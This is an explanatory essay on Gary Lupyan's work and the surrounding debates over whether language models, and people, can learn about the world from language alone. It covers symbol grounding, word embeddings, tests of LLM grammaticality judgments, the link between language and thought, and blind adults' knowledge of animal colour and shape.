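# Gary Lupyan on what language models can learn from language alone

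## Lupyan's research and the question of grounding

Gary Lupyan is a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who studies how language affects thought, memory and perception. According to his university profile, his research questions include whether a verbal label changes how people sort objects into categories and whether some ideas are unthinkable without language. More recently he has turned to large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. He argues that language holds a compressed model of the world, and that a strong enough statistical learner can recover much of that model from words.

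Ordinary human experience tells us little about how much a learner could know about the world from words alone, because most people get words and sensations together. Someone who knows that snow is cold has usually heard it said and has also touched snow. A text-only model learns from text without images, sound or a robot body. Long before such models existed, many cognitive scientists had reasons to think that a learner could not learn much about the world from words alone.

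### The dictionary problem

Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) gave the difficulty its best-known form. Someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese would look up a word, find other Chinese words, look those up, and find more of the same. They would never get from a character to the thing it refers to, such as a horse or a cup of tea. Scholars have deciphered dead languages from texts alone, but Harnad points out that they already had a first language and a lifetime of experience, which a person learning Chinese as a first language from the dictionary would lack.

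This person lacks grounding, the connection between a word or internal representation and the thing it stands for. Harnad proposed building symbols up from the senses. A system would first learn to pick out categories from sensory input, and the names of those categories would serve as its elementary words. It could then learn many other words from descriptions. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from the phrase "a horse with stripes", and could recognise a zebra on first seeing one. On Harnad's account, then, only some words must be grounded directly in the senses. Banks and Connell (2022), in *Multi-dimensional sensorimotor grounding of concrete and abstract categories*, likewise hold that words cannot get their meaning solely from one another. They note that many theories now combine linguistic information with sensorimotor information, which comes from sensing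 and bodily action.

That leaves open how much of a concept has to come from the senses. *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?* (2026), which Lupyan wrote with Hunter Gentry and Martin Zettersten, illustrates the usual answer with water. People may learn its chemical formula from language, but they do not need language to find out that water is wet, and empiricist theorists have taken the wetness to be closer to the core of the concept. Animals also deal with water without a word for it. A link between words and the senses has experimental support, too. Rolf Zwaan and colleagues found in 2002 that people recognise a picture of an eagle with outstretched wings faster after reading about an eagle in the sky. Readers therefore seem to call up visual shape as they read. The result does not show whether a reader who could not do so would fail to understand the sentence.

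More rationalist theorists think innate concepts and abstract reasoning matter most. On either view, language comes later and serves to name or embellish what the mind got from other sources.

### Learning from the company words keep

Distributional semantics studies word meaning through the contexts in which words occur. A large body of text shows a word in thousands of uses, which provide evidence that the few definitions in Harnad's dictionary do not. The linguist J. R. Firth said that we know a word by "the company it keeps". Davis and Yee (2021), in *Building semantic memory from embodied and distributional language experience*, consider this approach alongside the sensorimotor one and treat both language and sensorimotor experience as sources of a person's knowledge.

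A simple program can go through a collection of texts and record which words appear within a few positions of each other. From the sentence "The snow was cold", it records "cold" as a neighbour of "snow". Elsewhere it finds "snow" near "winter" and "melted", and "ice" near "cold", "winter" and "melted". Because "snow" and "ice" share these neighbours, they are linked even if no sentence contains both. This kind of link is called second-order co-occurrence.

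A word embedding turns such patterns into a list of numbers, often a few hundred for each word. In the word2vec program, one version of which learns by guessing a word's neighbours, every word $w$ has a list $v_w$ and every possible neighbour $c$ has a list $u_c$. Both start out random. The program estimates the chance of finding $c$ near $w$ as

$$P(c \mid w) = \frac{\exp(u_c \cdot v_w)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(u_{c'} \cdot v_w)}$$

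where the dot product $u_c \cdot v_w$ grows as the two lists come to point in the same direction. Each time "cold" turns up beside "snow", training moves the numbers for "snow" a little towards those for "cold" as a neighbour. "Ice" goes through many of the same small moves because it has many of the same neighbours, and so it ends up close to "snow". Nobody has to tell the program that both are frozen water.

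The same procedure also yields grammar. Many words, such as "soup" and "night", can fill the gap in "The ___ was cold", but "melted" cannot. Contreras Kallens and Christiansen (2024) point out that grammatical categories already carry some meaning, since English nouns typically stand for things and English verbs for actions. Still, closeness between embeddings is only a rough guide to similarity in meaning. "Hot" and "cold" appear in similar contexts, so their embeddings tend to be close even though the words are opposites. Grand and Fedorenko (2018) examined the kinds of common knowledge that embeddings capture, and they also start from the premise that language can represent only part of what people's minds contain.

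Word2vec gives "snow" one embedding, whatever sentence the word appears in. An LLM works differently. It receives a stretch of text, such as "The snow was", and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Suppose it gives "cold" a probability of 0.2. The usual measure of its error is the negative logarithm of that number, $-\ln 0.2$, or about 1.61. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that "cold" would have received a slightly higher probability. At 0.5 the error would have been about 0.69. Over a whole text the quantity to reduce is

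$$L = -\sum_t \ln P(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the piece of text at position $t$.

An LLM improves on word2vec most in the part after the vertical bar, because it conditions its guess on a long run of preceding text rather than a handful of neighbouring words. If the passage has described a film crew scattering shredded paper over a street in July, "fake" should be a likelier continuation of "The snow was" than "cold", and a model can predict this only by using the earlier text. Its internal representation of "snow" therefore changes from passage to passage. Lupyan and his co-authors concede that some predictions take little more than counting, such as learning that "morning" often follows "Good". They think that other predictions demand far more, and from there they argue that language helps build intelligence.

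This training produces a base model. Developers normally train it further to follow instructions, a much smaller step whose success depends on how good the base model is.

Like Harnad's learner, an LLM has only symbols as evidence. But it has vastly more of them, appearing in actual use, and its training rewards learning how they relate to one another.

### Words as cues

Lupyan's interest in how words affect the mind predates LLMs by more than a decade. In a 2007 experiment, he, David Rakison and James McClelland had people learn which of two kinds of "alien" to approach and which to avoid. All participants saw the same creatures and got the same feedback, but some also received a nonsense name for each kind. The names gave no information needed for the task, yet the participants who received them learned the categories faster. Names that only labeled categories the learners already had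 should have made no difference.

Words also affect perception in Lupyan's experiments. *Language can reveal the invisible, study shows* (Barncard, 2013) describes work in which Lupyan and Emily Ward showed a picture to one eye and flashed patterns at the other to keep participants from consciously seeing the picture. Participants were more likely to detect the hidden object if they had just heard its name, and less likely if they had heard the wrong name.

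In 2019 Lupyan and the psychologist Molly Lewis built a general account of word meaning on findings of this sort. They contrasted it with what they called words-as-mappings, the view that a person first acquires the concept of a knife and then attaches the word "knife" to it. (The philosopher Jerry Fodor went further and held that the concept is innate.) In Lupyan and Lewis's view, words-as-cues, a word acts on the listener's mental state. What it brings to mind depends on the context, and many such encounters help shape a person's knowledge. Jeffrey Elman had already argued that words operate directly on mental states and that the mind contains no dictionary of stored entries.

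Lupyan and Lewis raised two objections to the mapping view. First, languages divide the world differently, which would be odd if their words all labelled the same ready-made concepts. Russian speakers, for example, ordinarily treat the hand as part of the arm, and the phrase that picks it out does not translate the English "hand" exactly. Second, meanings shift with context, as when the rest of a sentence leads a reader to take "fish" to mean something like a shark. A defender can reply that each word has a fixed core meaning, which context then adjusts. Lupyan and Lewis answered that they knew of no independent evidence for cores both abstract and precise enough to produce all of a word's senses. This leaves the defender to supply that evidence, but it does not prove that no such cores exist.

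Pierce Edmiston and Lupyan argued in 2015 that words activate a more general idea of a category than cues such as a dog's bark do. A bark comes from a particular dog, and its pitch gives some indication of the animal's size, while the word "dog" does not vary in this way. In an experiment from Lupyan's later work, researchers asked people to name members of a category identified by a label such as "animals", a list of examples, or a definition. The label drew the most typical answers, which fits the claim, although the effect was stronger for some categories than for others.

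Lupyan and Lewis also used word embeddings to study what knowledge a learner might pick up from language use. The results were uneven, and fairly representative of what the technology could do shortly before LLMs took over. A model trained on Wikipedia could complete the analogy that leopards are to cats as wolves are to dogs, but when lions replaced leopards, it returned "bulls", "eagles" and "donkeys" instead of "wolves".

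Lupyan's account of language includes a role for perception. In *How Language Programs the Mind*, Lupyan and Bergen (2016) argue that language works by manipulating sensorimotor representations. A cue needs something to act on, and in people much of that comes from the senses. This position conflicts with Harnad's only if someone takes the words-as-cues view to mean that words could work without any such material, which the experiments on sighted, hearing adults cannot show.

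### How much of language is abstract

The examples that favour perception tend to be words like "knife" and "water". In 2018 Lupyan and the linguist Bodo Winter asked how representative such words are. They argued that abstract words are common throughout language and include many besides the usual examples of "freedom" and "justice". People use words such as "because", "idea" and "try" in ordinary conversation, yet no one could explain them by pointing at something. Lupyan and Winter suggested that language itself may be the best source of knowledge about abstract meanings.

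They connected this with the puzzle of why languages don't have more iconic words, which are words like "meow" whose form resembles their meaning. As Trott explains in *Why isn't language more iconic?*, one would expect more of them because children seem to learn them earlier and more easily. Lupyan and Winter answered that resemblance gets in the way of abstraction. A form that imitates one sound or sight stays tied to it, whereas an arbitrary form like "animal" can cover cats and herrings equally well. This extends the point about the bark and the word "dog" to whole vocabularies.

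A simple perceptual theory has trouble explaining abstract words, but their meanings might come from other sources. One proposal is emotion, since abstract words tend to be more strongly positive or negative than concrete ones. Winter (2022) confirmed this tendency in ratings from ten languages but found that emotional grounding fits only a small subset of abstract concepts. Another candidate is innate knowledge of things such as causality and time, which Lupyan and Zettersten contrast with the idea that our concepts draw on experience with language. Researchers who appeal to innate knowledge can still apply the mapping view to all words, with "dog" and "spoon" naming divisions that people find in nature and abstract words naming concepts that people are born with.

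The most serious rival view is that language builds on perception. Utsumi (2022), in *A test of indirect grounding of abstract concepts using multimodal distributional semantics*, describes Max Louwerse's version, in which concrete words link to perceptual features and abstract words link to concrete ones. "Democracy" would be linked to perception through words like "ballot" and "crowd", as in Harnad's zebra example but with a longer chain. This view is compatible with nearly everything Lupyan and Winter observed about vocabulary, but it leads to a different conclusion because it treats language as a shortcut to a perceptual system that exists independently of language.

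In *A Future of Words*, Borghi (2020) stays closer to Lupyan. The instances of a concept like "logic" are few and have little in common, so learners depend more on other people to tell them what the word covers. Borghi argues that this does not bring back the dictionary problem, because abstract words still point to their referents. Lupyan and Winter seem to have a strong argument that direct perception cannot account for many word meanings. But a survey of vocabulary cannot show whether language could supply those meanings to a learner with no perception at all. Lupyan still held the broader view in a 2025 conference talk, *Language as a categorical overlay on thought and perception*, which maintained that many concepts, including some that seem very basic, may derive from experience with language.

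### Three separate questions

Arguments about learning from language often conflate what text contains, what a learner extracts from it, and whether the result is understanding, although different evidence is relevant to each.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funded a project of Lupyan's on the premise that tracking which words occur together can reveal things that seem to require direct experience, such as the coldness of snow. Wingfield and Connell observe that distributional models have difficulty working out novel actions for objects, at least in part because texts cover only what people have talked or written about. But failure is less informative than success about what text contains, because a weak program can miss information that is present, and a stronger one trained on the same text may find it.

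People may not use all the information in the texts of their language. They could learn that snow is cold entirely by touching it, even if many texts imply it. The NSF project therefore also aimed to find out how much people use this information. The investigators planned to collect statements about the world from native speakers of eight languages and compare them with information extracted automatically from texts in the same languages. If differences between the texts predict differences in what the speakers know, that is some evidence that people learn from language. The investigators also planned a quasi-experimental design to get better evidence of causation than a correlation provides. Researchers can also separate the effects of language and perception by studying people blind from birth, who hear about colours without seeing them. To find out what an LLM has learned from text, researchers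 can question the trained model or examine its internal representations.

Understanding is harder to test because the parties disagree about what would count as evidence of it. Suppose a text-only model correctly answers every question about snow, including questions nobody has asked before. Someone who thinks understanding a word means being able to use it will be inclined to say the model understands. Lake and Murphy, in *Word Meaning in Minds and Machines*, would still ask how the model's words connect to perception and action, which correct answers alone would not show.

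## Lupyan's argument that language helps build intelligence

In their 2026 paper, Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten suggest that learning a language may be part of what makes a system intelligent, whether that system is a person or a machine. This is a bolder claim than saying that text contains a great deal of information about the world. An encyclopedia contains such information too, but it helps only someone who can already think. They also suggest that AI researchers may have had things backwards in long treating language as a problem that a sufficiently intelligent machine would solve. Alan Turing proposed conversation as a test of machine intelligence on much the same assumption.

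### The argument in steps

They do not number their premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The vocabulary of a language contains abstractions that few people could invent but almost anyone can learn.
2. Many minds produced these abstractions over generations, so anyone who learns the language inherits the results of other people's thinking.
3. To predict varied text well, a powerful enough learner has to model what produced the text, and not only the patterns in the words.
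4. LLMs learned language in this way, and acquired a wide range of other abilities along with it.
5. In people, too, changes in experience with language lead to changes in thinking.
6. Language therefore probably helps to build human-like intelligence, in machines and in people.

Number words are the authors' clearest example of an inherited abstraction. Few people, if any, would come up with words for exact quantities on their own, but children learn them along with the rest of their language. Someone who knows the word "nine" can remember that there were nine goats yesterday and count today's goats to check that none are missing. The authors cite a 2011 study by Spaepen and colleagues, which found that people without number words struggle to represent exact quantities, even when they live in a society that uses numbers.

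Predicting text can require modelling the world, as in the sentence "Ana had nine eggs and broke four, so she had only ___ left." Knowing which words often follow "only" helps very little, but a learner that can keep track of quantities will do better on this sentence and countless others like it. The authors think that the pressure to predict such text, across stories, recipes and scientific findings, leads a network to model the human *Umwelt*, a German word biologists use for the world as a particular kind of animal experiences it. On this view, an LLM learns about the world as people perceive it and talk about it.

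Still, training rewards any method that lowers the prediction error, including memorised sums and other shortcuts. A network benefits from modelling the world only where shortcuts fail, and how often they fail is an empirical question. The authors point to work suggesting that LLMs have picked up perceptual and causal relationships from text. They also note that LLMs acquire abilities that many researchers considered prerequisites for learning language. One of these, which an untrained network lacks, is pragmatic inference, or working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words.

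### The missing comparison

The success of LLMs supports the conclusion only if it came from training on language in particular. Perhaps any sufficiently large network would have become just as capable by learning to predict some other rich source of data. Lupyan and his co-authors recognise this, and write that the most direct test would compare networks trained on language with networks trained only on nonlinguistic data, using nonlinguistic versions of the tasks. They expect nonlinguistic data to be enough, and usually better than language, for the kinds of intelligence that other animals have. But they predict that networks trained only on nonlinguistic data would struggle with analogies, sophisticated reasoning about other minds, and learning a wide range of skills unrelated to survival.

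They do not run this comparison, and it would be hard to run well. The networks would need to be the same size and learn from comparable amounts of data, and someone would have to decide what counts as nonlinguistic. Silent video of people counting on their fingers or teaching a child to cook contains no words, but it contains products of human culture. If a network trained on such video did well, the reason might be human culture more generally. If the network trained on text did better, it could have benefited from the millions of written solutions and explanations in its data rather than from anything special about words and grammar.

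Reinforcement learning raises another difficulty. The authors describe the further training that follows text prediction as relatively small, but they mean supervised training on examples of tasks such as summarising a document. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, receives a score, and becomes more likely to produce high-scoring answers. The score may come from people's preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program works. Developers of recent reasoning models rely heavily on this method. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, had already observed that developers were turning to such specialised methods because scaling up prediction improved reasoning and other practical abilities less consistently than it improved grammar.

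A reasoning model's skill at mathematics is therefore poor evidence of what prediction alone can teach. This is less of a problem for the broader claim about language, because reinforcement learning starts from a base model that has already learned from text, and much of what it improves is reasoning that the model writes out in words before answering. Lupyan and his co-authors compare this written reasoning to inner speech.

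They also caution against taking the analogy between LLMs and people too far, because an LLM encounters orders of magnitude more language than any person does. Evidence about what language does for human thinking therefore has to come from people.

### Have language models learned language?

The argument also assumes that LLMs have learned language. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, argued that they had not. They reasoned that someone who has learned a rule of grammar should apply it consistently and recognise violations of it. They asked three OpenAI models whether each of 80 English sentences was grammatically correct, repeating each question ten times. Half the sentences were grammatical. The models were right in 57% of the 2,400 responses, when guessing would give 50%. They answered yes about three quarters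 of the time, and none of them beat chance on the ungrammatical sentences. Their answers to the same question also varied between repetitions. The 80 native speakers in the study were far more accurate on the ungrammatical sentences, and their answers became more consistent with repetition.

Hu, Mahowald, Lupyan and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, replied that a person can speak grammatically without being able to say what makes a sentence grammatical. Asking a model whether a sentence is grammatically correct also tests whether it knows what "grammatically correct" means. They paired each sentence with one that differed only in the relevant grammatical feature, as "The dogs in the garden are asleep" differs from "The dogs in the garden is asleep". They then calculated the surprisal of each version, the same sum of negative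 logarithms that training reduces. A model gets a pair right if the grammatical version has the lower surprisal.

On this measure the models scored at or near 100% on every construction except centre embedding, in which one clause sits inside another. People also did badly on that construction, getting 47.1% of their judgments right. The difference in surprisal also predicted which sentences people would accept, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.67 for the two models tested. Some of the supposed human errors looked more like ordinary disagreement about English. For example, 43% of participants accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which Dentella and colleagues had counted as ungrammatical. Hu and colleagues also gave four models the exact prompt that the human participants had seen. The two older models stayed near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than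 the people.

The original team, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), objected in *Reply to Hu et al* that more than half of the sentences were new and that choosing the better of two sentences is a different task from judging one. They also argued that if surprisal reflects grammaticality, some cut-off should separate good sentences from bad ones. The best cut-off they found was right only 58% to 60% of the time. The cut-off argument is weak because surprisal adds up over a sentence. A long grammatical sentence full of rare words will often have higher surprisal than a short ungrammatical one, even in a model with perfect grammar. Comparing matched pairs removes this problem.

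Their complaint about scoring is better. The models were supposed to answer C for correct or N for incorrect, but Hu and colleagues accepted "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as correct. The reply gives only this example, so it is unclear how much the scoring helped the newer models. Dentella and colleagues had also warned that if researchers can dismiss any test that works for humans as unsuitable for LLMs, the claim that LLMs have human-like language becomes impossible to refute. That worry is reasonable, but the result from the human prompt partly addresses it.

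In *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025) tested a newer reasoning model, o3-mini-high, on 26 mostly harder prompts. The model accepted "Fewer athletes have been to Beijing than I have", which sounds fine until one tries to work out what it means. When asked for an ungrammatical sentence, it produced a bizarre but grammatical one. In one set, it correctly rejected all 11 ungrammatical sentences but also rejected three of the five grammatical ones, whereas the earlier models had been biased towards answering yes. One of the three was "Jimmy expected himself to win Saul", which works if Saul is, for example, a pet offered as a prize. Many people would presumably reject it too, but the study had no human comparison group. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge this, along with the small number of test sentences.

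They also asked the model to draw a syntactic tree for "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John", a sentence that is missing a verb. Lupyan (2025) discussed this request in *Large language models have learned to use language*, a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald (2025). Their article, *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, had argued that LLMs can inform the study of language without making linguistic theory obsolete. Lupyan replied that "what counts is use" and gave the example of his five-year-old, a highly competent speaker who cannot draw a parse tree or explain what is wrong with a sentence.

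This seems right about the tree and about most requests to judge or explain grammar, but it covers less of what Murphy and colleagues found than Lupyan suggests. When someone asks for an ungrammatical sentence and gets a grammatical one, the model hasn't met a request made in ordinary language, which looks like a failure to use language properly.

Lupyan also reported an informal experiment on this kind of skill. Participants wrote grammatical sentences that were as meaningless as possible. They then rated the meaningfulness of one another's sentences and some by GPT-5, and guessed which came from a machine. One sentence was "Let velvet measure tomorrow with raisins". The ratings showed no detectable difference between the human and GPT-5 sentences. Lupyan does not say how many people took part, and a small experiment can easily miss a real difference, so the result is more an illustration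 than evidence.

Base models assign lower probabilities to ungrammatical sentences, but in his preliminary tests they apparently could not judge grammaticality when asked. They could write something implausible, such as a sentence about a barking cat, but struggled to write anything ungrammatical or truly meaningless. The ability seemed to appear after further training on even a small set of instructions and responses that contained no grammaticality judgments. This fits the idea that a little extra training lets a model use what it has already learned from text. It fits less well with the results of Murphy and colleagues, whose model had received much more training and still failed to write ungrammatical sentences on request. Neither set of tests is large enough to settle the question.

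Futrell and Mahowald (2026) side with Lupyan in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, their response to the commentaries. They single out a prompt about an invented word, "glart", that can be either a noun or a verb, and say that even as professional linguists they were unsure how to answer it. When they tried it on the latest versions of ChatGPT and Claude, both models handled it very well. But the string of "glarts" they print differs from the one in the original study, so this may not be an exact repeat. They also say that they do not generally endorse judging models by one-off prompts.

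Lupyan's larger argument requires LLMs to use language well and to have gained other abilities by learning it, but it doesn't require them to have human-like grammar. His side has much the stronger case here, since people now hold long, coherent conversations with these systems. The tests of grammatical judgment bear more on whether LLMs are good models of how people know language.

### Is thought independent of language?

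Some researchers who agree with Lupyan about grammar disagree with him about thought. Kyle Mahowald and Anna Ivanova, who worked with him on the reply to Dentella and colleagues, also co-wrote a paper that separates two kinds of linguistic competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, including oddities such as "a beautiful five days in New York", where "a" goes with a plural. Functional competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world, which also takes reasoning, world knowledge and social skill. Mahowald and colleagues judged that LLMs were close to human level in formal English but that their functional competence was patchy. They attributed this partly to next-word prediction, which they thought was sufficient for formal competence but not necessarily for functional competence.

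The distinction comes from research on the brain, which Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) review in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*. A network of areas, mostly in the left hemisphere, responds when people understand or produce sentences, whether they hear, read or sign them. In brain scans, it responds little when people do arithmetic, solve logic problems, read computer code or think about what someone else believes. Some people with severe aphasia, the loss of language after a stroke or other brain damage, can still do all of these kinds of thinking that researchers have tested. Some people with intellectual disabilities, meanwhile, have nearly typical language. Fedorenko and colleagues conclude that language reflects the sophistication of human thought rather than producing it. They add that languages look well designed for communication. For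 example, common words tend to be short, and words that depend on each other tend to stay close together.

They also answer the example of number words. They accept that people can use the word "nine" to compress the sight of nine objects into a symbol, but they argue that the numeral "9" does the same and that mathematical reasoning does not activate the language network. This is a good objection to the idea that people need words to calculate. It is weaker against Lupyan's point about where the concept comes from, because "9" is also a cultural invention that people ordinarily learn from others, usually with the help of number words.

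Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten reply with evidence from people whose access to language differs. Deaf children who grow up without a conventional sign language have difficulty with spatial reasoning and with theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think. Fedorenko and colleagues stress that such children can still learn mathematics, reason about causes and acquire sophisticated knowledge, although some kinds of reasoning develop late. The two accounts are compatible. The children's achievements count against the claim that complex thought is impossible without language, and their difficulties suggest that language helps. The difficulties do not show exactly how it helps, because a child without a shared language also misses most conversation and much of what other people could teach.

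The evidence from aphasia is mixed in a similar way. Lupyan and his co-authors cite impairments in nonverbal reasoning and in attending to a single feature, such as the colour that cherries and bricks have in common. Fedorenko and colleagues respond that brain damage often affects neighbouring areas, so a reasoning problem may have nothing to do with the loss of language. One person who reasons normally after losing language shows that adults do not always need language to reason, but an average impairment across a group of patients is much harder to interpret.

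Experiments on healthy adults avoid the problem of brain damage. In a study Lupyan published in 2009, students were worse at picking the odd one out of three objects when another task occupied their language and the answer depended on one easily named feature. A person with a severe naming impairment had shown a similar pattern. Fedorenko and colleagues argue that some behavioural effects of this kind cannot be attributed to the language network with certainty. In an interview about their paper, the philosopher Guy Dove told The New York Times (2024) that they go too far, because language can enhance thoughts that do not require it.

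### Names and new categories

Zettersten and Lupyan, in *Finding categories through words* (2020), tested whether people learn a new category more easily when its features have familiar names. They began with nearly three million responses from an online survey in which people named colours, and measured how far people agreed on each one. If $N$ people name a colour and $n_i$ of them give the $i$-th name, the measure is

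$$D = \frac{\sum_i n_i(n_i - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

This is the chance that two responses picked at random will match. It was 0.67 for a clear blue and 0.06 for a murky yellow, which people most often called "mustard".

Participants saw circles made up of three colours and sorted them into two categories, learning from feedback over 24 trials. One colour always indicated the category. The rule was equally simple for everyone, but 25 people learned it with colours that were easy to name and 25 with colours that were hard to name. The group with easy-to-name colours sorted 84.0% of the circles correctly, compared with 67.7% for the other group.

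The two decisive colours in this experiment, blue and orange, differed more than their counterparts in the hard-to-name group, so they might also have been easier to tell apart. Zettersten and Lupyan therefore repeated the experiment with red and brown, which are more alike than the hard-to-name pair. The easy-to-name group still scored higher, at 82.7% against 75.0%, though the gap was smaller. In a later version with more carefully matched colours, 39 students learned both kinds of category and scored 77.6% with easy-to-name colours and 65.5% with hard-to-name ones. The effect also appeared with irregular shapes and, more weakly, when both groups saw the same tangram figures in different orientations.

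The researchers think a name helps by providing a ready-made hypothesis. "It's the red ones" is easier to think of and test than a guess about a pinkish purple. But familiarity could also explain the result, since nobody assigned the names at random and colours with agreed names may be more familiar. Lupyan's earlier experiment with the alien creatures did vary names independently of experience, and it also suggested that names help. Together, the results make a good case that names help adults learn categories. But most people in the hard-to-name groups learned the categories too, and all of the participants had known a language since childhood, so the experiments can't show what their minds would have been like without one.

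### Why separate networks do not settle the question

A brain scan shows which areas are active while someone does a task, but not how that person became able to do it. A child might learn to reason about other people's beliefs partly by hearing them talk about what they think and want. As an adult, the same person might do this reasoning in areas outside the language network, and a stroke that destroyed their language could leave the ability intact. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten think this ability, called theory of mind, may work like this, because people with aphasia largely keep it while deaf children without early sign language struggle with it. They also suggest that language processing becomes more specialised as people gain experience with language, so its separation from other kinds of thinking in the brain may be partly a result of learning.

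Lupyan and his co-authors make the same argument about LLMs. A model may use one set of internal mechanisms to make verbs agree with nouns and another to diagnose a patient, but that would not show that its medical ability is independent of language, since it learned medicine from text. In a preprint of their paper, they say that the performance of LLMs fails to support the distinction between formal and functional competence. That seems too strong, because the distinction can still be useful for describing what a model does well or badly, even if both kinds of competence come from the same training. Mahowald and colleagues themselves accept that people can convey much of human knowledge through language, and that a model can therefore learn it from language.

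Fedorenko and colleagues cite evidence that in young children the language network is already separate from the systems for reasoning, and argue that this counts against an early stage at which thinking relies on language. But the evidence starts at around age four, after years of exposure to language. They acknowledge that researchers do not know how these brain areas change between six months and three years, when children begin to connect words with meanings, because precise brain imaging is so difficult at that age. They also acknowledge studies in which teaching children or other primates a word or symbol for "same" helped them solve problems about relationships between things.

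The separation of the networks is therefore compatible with both views of development, so it does not support Lupyan's. Better evidence would come from comparing deaf children who first encounter sign language at different ages but have similar schooling and family lives. If the children who start later catch up on particular kinds of reasoning only once they begin to sign, it would be hard to argue that language merely gave them a way to express thoughts they already had.

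## What word patterns reveal about appearance and colour

People who are blind from birth learn through touch and hearing as well as language, but they cannot feel or hear what colour a crow is. Studies have nevertheless found that blind adults know that red and orange are similar and differ from blue and green, and that a blind four-year-old named Kelli knew that people can perceive colours only with their eyes. These findings count against John Locke, who doubted that explanation could make up for a lack of sight and argued that a blind person who learned that marigolds are yellow might think "yellow" described their texture. Researchers still disagree about how blind people learn such things.

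### Knowing what animals look like

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, compared 20 congenitally blind adults with two sighted groups, 20 people in the laboratory and 35 online. In the main task, blind participants and the sighted laboratory group sorted cards naming 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. For each of the 435 possible pairs of animals, the researchers counted how many people in each group had put the two together, then correlated the two groups' counts. The correlation was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and 0.35 for colour. Averaging over a group hides some disagreement. A single blind person's colour piles had an average correlation of only 0.12 with the sighted group's, compared with 0.53 for a single sighted person's.

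Blind people did best on shape, then texture, then colour. This is the reverse of what we would expect if they had learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions such as "elephants are grey", because sighted people find colour the easiest of the three to describe. On the measure of naming agreement that Zettersten and Lupyan used for colours, the sighted participants' descriptions of their piles scored 0.47 for colour, 0.17 for texture and 0.11 for shape.

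Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that ostriches are birds, and that birds have feathers and wings, can infer that ostriches have them too. This reasoning helps little with colour, since animals as different as polar bears, swans and sheep are all white.

The cases where the groups disagreed support this better than the averages do. When the researchers asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich had the most different shape, 65% of the sighted group chose the parrot, presumably because the other two have long necks and legs. In the blind group, 63% chose the giraffe, the only one that is not a bird. Half of the blind participants said hippos have fur and 30% said elephants do, which is a sensible guess about a mammal. Inference was sometimes more accurate than sight. More than half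 of the blind group correctly said sharks have scales, as one would expect of a fish, while 75% of the sighted group said skin. Shark scales are too fine to see easily.

Kim and colleagues could not rule out an explanation that goes back to Locke. Blind people know from touch what "round" means, so a description of an animal's shape may tell them more than a description of its colour. This would explain why colour came last, but it doesn't explain as well why so many people thought hippos had fur.

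### Absorbing patterns or drawing inferences

Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan thought that the study had dismissed language too quickly. In *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, they gave similar tests to word embeddings. To test whether the embeddings captured what covers a shark, for example, they measured whether "shark" was closer to "skin" or to "feathers". The embeddings picked the right covering well above chance. The distances between animal names also correlated with how both groups of people had sorted the animals, although the embeddings captured colour much less well than shape.

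The embeddings also recovered some of the animals' taxonomy. This matters because a blind person who infers that ostriches have feathers must first have learned that ostriches are birds. If people can learn that from patterns in language, then inferring an animal's features from its kind may itself depend on those patterns.

In *Inference is key to learning appearance from language*, Kim, Elli and Bedny replied that they had never meant to reject language as a source, and that blind people may well learn taxonomy from it. They doubted that anyone learns that lions have fur by tracking how often "lion" appears in the same contexts as "fur". On every dimension, blind and sighted people matched each other better than either group matched the model. The model also made errors that people never made, such as giving goldfish feathers. Kim and colleagues judged that the model agreed with people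 about shape but not texture, although Lewis and colleagues had reported a significant correlation for texture too.

Another task in the Lewis letter shows a similar gap. When people judged the similarity of words such as "twinkle", "flare" and "sparkle", the blind and sighted groups' judgments correlated at 0.90. The embeddings correlated at 0.63 with the blind group's judgments and 0.59 with the sighted group's.

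This gap is a good reason to doubt that embeddings capture everything people know about appearance, but a stronger learner might have done better with the same text. The two accounts are also more alike than they first appear. "Ostrich" appears in much the same contexts as the names of other birds, so its embedding ends up near theirs, and therefore nearer to "feathers", even if few texts mention an ostrich's feathers. This is a crude generalisation from the kind of animal, and Kim and colleagues accepted that a model could make such inferences implicitly. The hippos with fur could have come from deliberate reasoning about mammals or from something more automatic.

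In *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors*, Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis questioned the evidence about colour. Kim and colleagues had assumed that sighted people often mention what they can easily describe, but people rarely say what their listeners already know. In 750 million words from film and television subtitles, the colour mentioned most often was not the typical one for 23 of the 30 animals. "White elephant", for instance, was more common than "grey elephant". Only a quarter of the colour descriptions gave the typical colour. Someone who learned from such descriptions would form inconsistent ideas about animal colours, and the blind participants' ideas were indeed inconsistent.

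In their reply, *Language, but not co-occurrence statistics, is useful for learning animal appearance*, Kim, Elli and Bedny pointed out that blind participants who named the colours of their piles still favoured the typical colours and had not simply repeated the most common word pairings. Some of those pairings came from phrases like "Red Lion Hotel" and "Pink Panther", which do not lead people to think that lions are red or panthers pink. Listeners also notice what a remark implies, so "this crow is white" suggests to them that most crows are not.

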